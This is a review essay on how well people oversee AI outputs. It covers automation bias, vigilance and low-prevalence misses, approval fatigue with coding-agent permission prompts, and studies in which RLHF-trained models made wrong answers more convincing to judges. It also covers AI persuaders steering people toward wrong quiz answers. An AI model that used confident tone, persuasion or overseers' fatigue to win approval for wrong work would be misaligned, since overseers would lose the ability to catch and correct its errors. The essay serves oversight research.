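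What might fix the problem depends on whether it comes from AI advice or from advice in general. If people trust machines too much, warnings about AI errors could help, and Qazi and colleagues have since tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. If people lean towards any answer they see before making up their own minds, a warning about machines doesn't address the cause, and changing when they see the answer would make more sense.

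### Noticing that the AI has got worse

In all of these experiments, the participants did not know how reliable the AI was, but its reliability was constant or nearly constant. In practice, an AI may get worse after an update or when it is used on unfamiliar kinds of patients, and its users are supposed to notice.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

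The physicians did not follow the AI blindly. In the last stage, every AI answer was wrong, so they must have rejected at least 58% of the answers to score 58%. Someone who accepted every answer would have gone from 90% to 0%. Yet most of the physicians didn't report that the system had stopped working. A physician who keeps disagreeing with the AI may blame difficult recordings or their own limited skill. This is a serious problem for the hospital, which can withdraw a failing system only if somebody reports it or other monitoring detects the failure.

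Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing, but this didn't improve performance. In the last stage, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the study, the 13-point gap could be partly luck, but the result doesn't support the idea that forming an opinion first protects people. The last stage also had deliberately mismatched audio and visual cues, which may have made first opinions less reliable.

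In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, by contrast, Xu reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians. This is compatible with the previous finding, because less deference improves accuracy only when the person's own answer is better than the AI's.

Neely also lists the study's limits: it tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. A slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice.

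The physicians listening to heart sounds had to judge the AI against their own diagnoses. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) made the task easier in one respect by telling physicians the patient's outcome after every decision. The 105 physicians in the first experiment treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The classification was worthless, since 70% of the patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was worthless too, since 70% of the patients recovered with or without it.

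Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Patients classed as highly sensitive | Patients classed as barely sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
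| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct rating: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct rating: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians believed the classification both times. Vinas and colleagues suggest that the physicians also limited their own evidence. Anyone who gives the drug to 27 of 30 "sensitive" patients sees many recoveries with the drug but only three patients without it, too few to show whether the others would have recovered anyway.

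Physicians in the first experiment had some reason to keep believing the AI. A typical physician saw about 27 treated patients of one type and 17 of the other. In groups that small, chance could produce a gap of more than 25 percentage points in recovery rates, so equal rates could not rule out a modest real difference between the types. Continued belief was harder to justify in the second experiment, where a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate. That result is very unlikely if the drug works as well as it was rated.

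Some physicians may have misread the question. The ratings for "sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who reported how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered without treatment, would answer about 70. This misreading might explain why the ratings were so high in the second experiment, but it can't explain why they were about 20 points higher for one type of patient than for the other.

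Neither experiment included a classification from a human expert, so the objection to Qazi's trial applies here too. In fact, the researchers had found the same pattern a year earlier, when they gave the same task to ordinary internet users without stressing that the classification came from an AI. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this AI's reliability didn't predict which patients they treated. The physicians had no information about the patients besides the AI's label, whereas in practice a doctor would have test results and a medical history to check it against.

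### The score for accepting everything

An overseer adds accuracy only by beating simple deference, which means accepting every answer the AI gives. Let A be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its right answers that the overseer keeps, and r the share of its wrong answers that the overseer replaces with right ones. The final accuracy is

A × f + (1 − A) × r

An overseer who always accepts the AI's answer is exactly as accurate as the AI, with accuracy A. To do better, the overseer must correct more answers than they spoil, so (1 − A) × r must be larger than A × (1 − f), where r is the share of wrong answers they correct and f is the share of right answers they keep. This gets harder as the AI improves. An overseer who spoils 1% of the right answers has to correct more than 3% of the wrong ones if the AI is 75% accurate, more than 9% if it is 90% accurate, and more than 99% if it is 99% accurate.

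People can beat both the AI and their own unaided score without examining the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses on the rest. The person scores 47.5% alone, and an AI scores 70%. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the others, the pair scores 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%. The person has learned nothing about which of the AI's other answers are wrong, even though the result looks like successful oversight.

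Recchia and colleagues suspect that this happened in the 2022 sandwiching experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They reanalysed the conversations about factual exam questions and found that longer ones tended to end in worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have led to better answers.

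This evidence is only suggestive, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations. The strategy can't explain the results on the other test, which used long stories that people had no time to read in full, so they rarely had knowledge of their own to rely on. The length of the conversation made no significant difference on that test.

If the explanation is right for the exam questions, the advantage will shrink as models improve. In the example, the person could add less than one percentage point to the score of an AI that is 98% accurate. If the person were wrong on 5% of the questions they thought they knew, the pair would score about 97%, which is lower than the AI would score alone.

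Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions on law, surgery and Lojban that few participants could answer unaided. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting freely with a 2023 model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. They also gave participants the questioning strategies that had seemed to work in the 2022 study, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer.

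Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the chat, significantly below the model's 75%. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, and the other half scored 69%. Reading both sides made people lean less towards the model and do better when it was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

The published figures also show that people fell short because, per 100 questions, they spoiled about 13 of the model's correct answers and corrected only about 9 of its wrong ones. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. To reach 71% overall, people must have got about 82% of the other questions right, so they went wrong on about 18% of the questions that the model had answered correctly.

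In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it, so people could succeed by following it without checking carefully. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Ordinary people can therefore find some errors this way, but in this experiment they found too few to make up for the right answers they rejected. In the group's main experiment, 20 minutes of online research didn't beat simple deference either.

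Experts with AI advice don't always do better than the AI alone. If the mammogram readers' rates held across the 40 later images, on which the AI's suggestions were 70% accurate, the inexperienced readers scored about 62%, the moderately experienced about 64%, and the very experienced about 71%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with an AI's help and 74% without it, while the AI alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. Those physicians would have done better to rely on the AI more, whereas the ones in Qazi's trial relied on it too much.

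Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better alone, the pair usually did better than either.

Always deferring to the model is a fair standard when all mistakes do equal harm, but it catches no errors, and overseers are often there to stop the few that would do serious harm. The participants who chatted with the model corrected 9 wrong answers for every 13 right ones they overturned. Their checking would therefore be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does at least one and a half times as much harm as overturning a right one, as with a dangerous prescription but not a trivia question.

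## How persuasive and confident outputs affect human verdicts

Wrong advice misleads people whether it comes from a machine or a person. An overseer who would reject a mistake stated hesitantly may approve the same mistake when it comes with a confident page of reasons. This matters when developers train models on human approval, because approval can rise either because answers become more accurate or because they become more convincing.

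### More correct or more convincing

Suppose a model is right on 50 of 100 questions, and judges approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A new version could raise overall approval from 60% to 68% by being right more often, or by making its wrong answers more convincing:

| Out of 100 answers | Old model | More correct | More convincing when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 50 | 70 | 50 |
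| Right answers approved | 40 | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 12 | 28 |
| All answers approved | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| False approval rate | 40% | 40% | 56% |

A developer who looks only at approval can't tell the two new versions apart, even though judges miss 8 fewer errors from the more correct version than from the old model, and 8 more from the more convincing version.

Comparing false approval rates can still mislead, because a better model makes a different mix of errors. Suppose the old model makes 20 obvious errors, of which judges approve 20%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they approve 70%. Its false approval rate is 45%. If a new model fixes all the obvious errors and changes nothing else, its rate is 70%, even though no wrong answer has become more convincing. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only the questions that both models get wrong. In the example, those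 are the questions with subtle errors, and judges approve 70% of the wrong answers from each model.

### The same content in a different tone

In an early experiment on tone, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had five language models answer requests in a normal, cautious or assertive style. The experiment did not keep correctness fixed across styles. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to look facts up online. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves, about 60 answers in each style.

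| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. These contained about twice as many errors as the cautious answers, but the crowdworkers marked only a third as many. The errors themselves differed between styles, so the table can't show how much of the difference in reporting came from tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

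Separate groups rated the answers' quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. A developer who trained a model on such ratings might therefore unintentionally make it more assertive. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained on human preferences and sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality.

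Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the tone of an AI's reasoning while keeping its content the same. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by the AI's step-by-step reasoning and its moral verdict. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly assigned the reasoning a hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly", "definitely") tone, and the three versions were almost the same length.

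| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported errors less often when the wording was confident than when it was hedged, by about ten percentage points. Their agreement and trust hardly changed, so asking about trust would again not have revealed the effect.

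Park and colleagues call the first column "detection", but it seems to include sound reasoning, where a reported error is a false alarm, because people reported errors about 58% of the time on flawed reasoning alone, higher than any figure in the column. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The drop was largest for missing steps, so confident wording probably hid some real flaws as well.

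The AI's verdict had a larger effect of the same kind. When it matched the answer in the benchmark the scenarios came from, people reported errors in about 46% of the flawed reasoning and 4% of the sound reasoning. When it didn't match, they reported errors in about 69% and 27%, respectively. The gap between the two rates was about 42 points in both cases. People who disliked the conclusion objected more often, whether or not the argument was flawed.

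People noticed missing steps least often, catching 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. Mathematicians have similar trouble with AI proofs that present a gap as a well-known result. A trained overseer might do better, because some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, and the participants were all judging moral questions with little at stake.

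### Explanations for wrong answers

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

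But 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. An explanation can therefore help overseers if it contains a fault they can see. The contradictions arose naturally, and there were only three, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. If the pattern is real, judges will lose a useful clue when a model learns to write more consistently without becoming more accurate.

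Good presentation can outweigh a difference in quality. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two AI answers they found more trustworthy, and many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

How an AI displays its uncertainty can also affect people's verdicts. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own final answers than people who saw it marked at the level of relations. The display's effect on confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Under every display, though, people were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

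### Judges of a model trained for approval

In these experiments, researchers chose the tone or the explanation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model would become more convincing on its own if its training rewarded something close to human approval. They compared small language models before and after such training and measured false approvals only on questions that both versions got wrong.

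In the reading task, 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions judged an AI's choice between two answers about a text, along with its argument for that choice. They had three minutes per question and could look at the text, but it was usually several thousand words, too long to read properly in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Judges did not know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

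The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs. One used a reward modeled on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a reward modeled on the preferences of people comparing chatbots on many kinds of requests. For programming, the reward was an automatic substitute for the simple tests that judges tended to write.

| Task and reward | False approvals, before → after training | All wrong verdicts, before → after training |
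| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading run and by 18.3 points in programming. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three runs, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. After the first reading run, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

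The judges don't seem to have become careless. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase in errors didn't come from just a few gullible people.

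The comparison is cleaner for reading than for programming. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so when both versions of the model were wrong, they gave the same answer and only their arguments differed. Two wrong programs can contain different errors, and Wen and colleagues counted a program as wrong if it failed any of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. Some of the increase could therefore reflect errors that were harder to find. In one published example, however, the trained model's program passed fewer tests than the untrained model's (27% against 58%), and the judge still accepted it.

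Judges also became more confident in wrong answers after the training, but the researchers' payment scheme makes those figures harder to interpret. For programming, a correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. A judge who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 for reporting 100% confidence and only $3.20 for reporting 75%. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule and warn against reading the reported confidence as probabilities. The pay doesn't explain the change after training, though, because it was the same for both versions of the model.

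To check the cause, the researchers also trained models with rewards based directly on whether their answers were correct, and had people judge a subset of the same questions. Accuracy rose, and false approvals rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the choice of reward mattered, and that further training doesn't automatically make wrong answers more convincing.

### Whether ordinary training was the cause

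Wen and colleagues presented their result as a natural consequence of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was far from standard.

In the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that the model could no longer answer most of the questions from them. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the originals and put the share of unanswerable questions at 86% to 88%. The reward model, which scored each answer during training, received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. It couldn't check an argument against the text, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

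Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with general chatbot preferences. They gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer base model, and had it reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

They also tested the newer model with reasoning but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text does seem to explain why the original model couldn't improve. In the original setup, however, reward had risen while accuracy fell, and that didn't happen here, so it must have depended on something else, such as the older model or the lack of reasoning. This doesn't fit the critique's summary, which attributes the original results entirely to the missing text.

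The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often judges would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue very convincingly for the other 28%, but it would probably let fewer errors through than a less accurate model. If judges approved 70% of its wrong answers, about 20 errors per 100 questions would get past them, compared with about 24 for a model that is right 49% of the time and has 47% of its wrong answers approved.

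In the programming task, the software cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited the length of the programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard for people to read. Their objection is weaker here because the model received most problems in full and they didn't rerun this task.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long document, and that long texts are commonly cut short because many companies lack the computing power to train on them. They also pointed out that human judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the full stories. The critics answered that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the paper never mentioned the missing text, which made the truncation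 look like a bug. In their reply, Wen and colleagues still described the result as unintended deception but accepted that people could disagree about what qualifies.

The reply is right that raters often can't check what they approve. But a model that can't see the evidence has little to gain by trying to be correct, and developers normally try to avoid training a model that way. The critique doesn't change the finding that judges approved many more of the same wrong answers when the trained model argued for them, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training causes this. The experiment is better evidence about training in which neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. Those conditions may also arise by accident on very hard tasks, and the critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

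### Changing an opinion and winning approval

Current models are much better persuaders than the small ones in that experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several frontier models with human persuaders in experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three studies, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

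In the first study, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn large bonuses. Practising against the AI and studying its replies didn't significantly improve the debaters' results. In a separate study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a chat with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

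The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12, and groups of persuaders that made more factual claims changed more minds.

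Changing someone's opinion differs from getting them to approve a wrong answer. The policy questions had no answer key, so a 13-point shift towards a proposal can't be counted as an error. The participants also weren't responsible for checking anything, whereas an overseer is told to look for mistakes and may have tests or documents to help. Someone who is easily persuaded on immigration policy might still judge computer code well.

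Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the persuaders' claims, and found that people were hardly more likely to feel their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Judges who respond to the number of claims in an AI's answer rather than their accuracy will approve wrong answers more often as the answers include more claims. But the participants weren't asked to identify false claims, so the study doesn't measure how many they would have found if they had tried.

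*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested how persuasion affects accuracy on quiz questions with known answers. A persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, steered people towards the right or the wrong answer. People who worked alone got about 70% right. Human persuaders arguing for wrong answers lowered accuracy to 62%, and Claude lowered it further. When the persuaders argued for right answers, Claude also raised accuracy more than the humans did. As in many debate experiments, the researchers decided which answer each persuader defended, so the results show how much a persuasive AI can lower accuracy when it argues for a wrong answer, but not how often it would argue for one.

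Persuasion also fades, but this helps less with verdicts than with opinions. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rater who approves a wrong answer might also doubt it a few months later, but by then the developer may already have trained a model on the approval.

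## How fatigue, rare errors and volume affect checking

A judge can also miss an error that is easy to see. Suppose a code reviewer approves a change with an obvious bug. The reviewer may have stopped paying attention after hours of reading. Bugs may be so rare that the reviewer no longer expects one. The reviewer may have had thirty changes to check, with two minutes for each. Or they may have relied on an AI tool for so long that they have lost some of their skill at spotting bugs.

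A mistaken approval looks the same in the records whether fatigue, rare errors or volume caused it, but the remedies differ. A break would help a tired reviewer but not one who has only two minutes to check each change. Most of the evidence on fatigue and rare targets comes from people searching screens for things such as submarines, weapons and tumours, and it may not apply to people who judge an AI's reasoning.

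### Two hours in front of a clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why trained radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth imitated their work in a laboratory, where observers watched a clock hand move round a plain white background in regular jumps and had to report the occasional double jump (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

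An observer who catches fewer signals may have got worse at telling them from the background, or may have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, which the opening section introduced, separates the two by using false alarms as well as catches:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is d′. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence a person wants before objecting, and a higher c means a stronger tendency to say that everything is fine. Suppose an observer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%:

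| | Caught | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, if only the criterion changed | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Later, if only sensitivity changed | 60% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Researchers have disagreed for sixty years about whether observers become stricter over time or lose sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe two papers from 1963 that reached opposite conclusions. A review in the 1970s found that observers consistently became stricter and only sometimes lost sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions tested.

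Some of that loss may be an artefact. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 3 sees 100 non-signals in each half hour. At first the observer catches 84% of the signals and raises two false alarms. Later the observer becomes stricter about what counts as a signal, catches 50%, and raises no false alarms. The formula can't handle a false alarm rate of zero, so researchers often enter half a false alarm, or 0.5%, which gives a d′ of 2.6. The observer seems to have lost sensitivity, although only the criterion changed. Daydreaming for a minute can have a similar effect on the figures, because people catch no signals and raise no false alarms during that time.

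Hemmerich and colleagues report that one recent study with a method suited to this problem found a stricter criterion (a shift towards saying "fine"), lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The shift towards saying "fine" is therefore better established than the loss of sensitivity, though Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task.

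Experts doing their real job may not decline as Mackworth's observers did. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. The share of cancers they found did not fall detectably over sessions of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman, and their average time per woman dropped from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds.

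In half of the trial, the two experts who read each set worked through it in opposite orders, and both became faster and recalled fewer women as they went on. Easier mammograms coming later in the sessions therefore can't explain the result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts' criterion for recalling women became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same. The experts may begin a session so cautiously that they recall women with hardly any signs of cancer, then stop recalling such women later. In a Norwegian programme that the paper cites, however, correct detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases with the same kind of shift, while false alarms fell by 19%.

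### Errors that hardly ever happen

About one in a hundred of the English women had cancer. Rarity also causes misses, even in people who have just started checking. In visual search experiments, a person looks at a picture for as long as they like and says whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that the miss rate can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% when experimenters change only how often the target appears.

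Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons between tasks in which 40% to 60% of the pictures had a target and tasks in which 1% to 30% did. The comparisons came from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one. Their criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell pictures with a target from those without, did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers couldn't get usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

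A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. A judge who wants to do the least harm should reject an output when the evidence against it is more than

[(1 − p) / p] × (harm of a false rejection / harm of a false approval)

times as likely to turn up in a wrong output as in a right one. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are. A judge who wants stronger evidence as errors become rarer is therefore doing something sensible. But if a false approval does 99 times as much harm, as it might with a prescription, the threshold at 1% should also be 1. People get into trouble when they adjust to how rare the errors are and not to how much harm they do.

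The opening section's example of 1,000 outputs assumed that the judge caught 60% of errors whether 10% or 1% of the outputs were wrong, but a real judge's catch rate might change with the error rate. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in a hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of the cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

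| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′, calculated from the rates above) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c, calculated from the rates above) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

At least one of the six laboratory readers found each of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed, and all six found seven of them. The criterion moved in the expected direction. Sensitivity also appears lower in the clinic, because a change of criterion alone would have cut false alarms to about 10%, and the clinic's rate was 20%. But that rate is based on only ten false alarms in 50 healthy cases, too few to show that sensitivity fell.

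The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people may look harder when they know they are being tested.

Even when errors are fairly common overall, each kind can be very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may exist because players had little chance to learn what the rare items looked like. A person checking an AI's answers has the same difficulty with a kind of mistake that appears once in a thousand answers.

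These results may not apply unchanged to judges of AI reasoning. A judge has to follow an argument to find its flaw, which is different from spotting a knife among other objects. Caruso and colleagues also found a much larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, and judges of AI outputs seldom get such feedback.

Without feedback, people may even shift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. As one category became rarer, people who got no feedback began to put more borderline items into it. Rating AI answers as harmful or harmless is more like this task. As a model improves, a rater might start to mark milder and milder answers as harmful, which would keep the false approval rate low but raise the number of false rejections.

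### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents ask their users for permission many times a day, and nearly all of the requests are harmless, so users have to watch for rare errors over a long session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click through without reading.

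The approval rate alone can't show whether a user is checking requests carefully. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests should be rejected. A careful user who rejects all 20, along with 10 harmless ones, approves 97%. A user who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 19 of the 20 bad requests.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do push back on some things. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different one, and a permission request gives them less to disagree with. The difference between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't show how carefully they read either one.

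Planting an error is a better test, and Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic checker that Anthropic sells as part of the product blocked 89% of the same commands.

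The testers also got worse over the session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This directly measures people checking an AI, but it doesn't isolate fatigue, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row is more tired and has also learned that dangerous ones are rare. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

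The post also doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers or the automatic checker in this test, so it is impossible to calculate d′ or to distinguish testers who read a command and thought it was fine from those who didn't read it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of commands chosen to be obviously bad, so many testers can't have been reading closely.

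Many users avoid permission requests altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". When people respond by turning the requests off, their approval rate doesn't cover the riskiest sessions, because those sessions have no requests to approve.

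### Twice as much code to review

Even a rested, alert judge may not have enough time. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Baig and colleagues, judges had only minutes per item, but neither team varied the limit, so the results don't show how much judges would have improved with more time. In visual search, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the size of the shift towards answering "no target", but the tasks with strict limits also tended to use simpler pictures.

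The English mammogram readers sped up by a quarter without missing noticeably more cancers, but they did so by choice and could slow down for a difficult case. A reviewer whose workload doubles has to spend less time on each item, skip some or let a queue build up.

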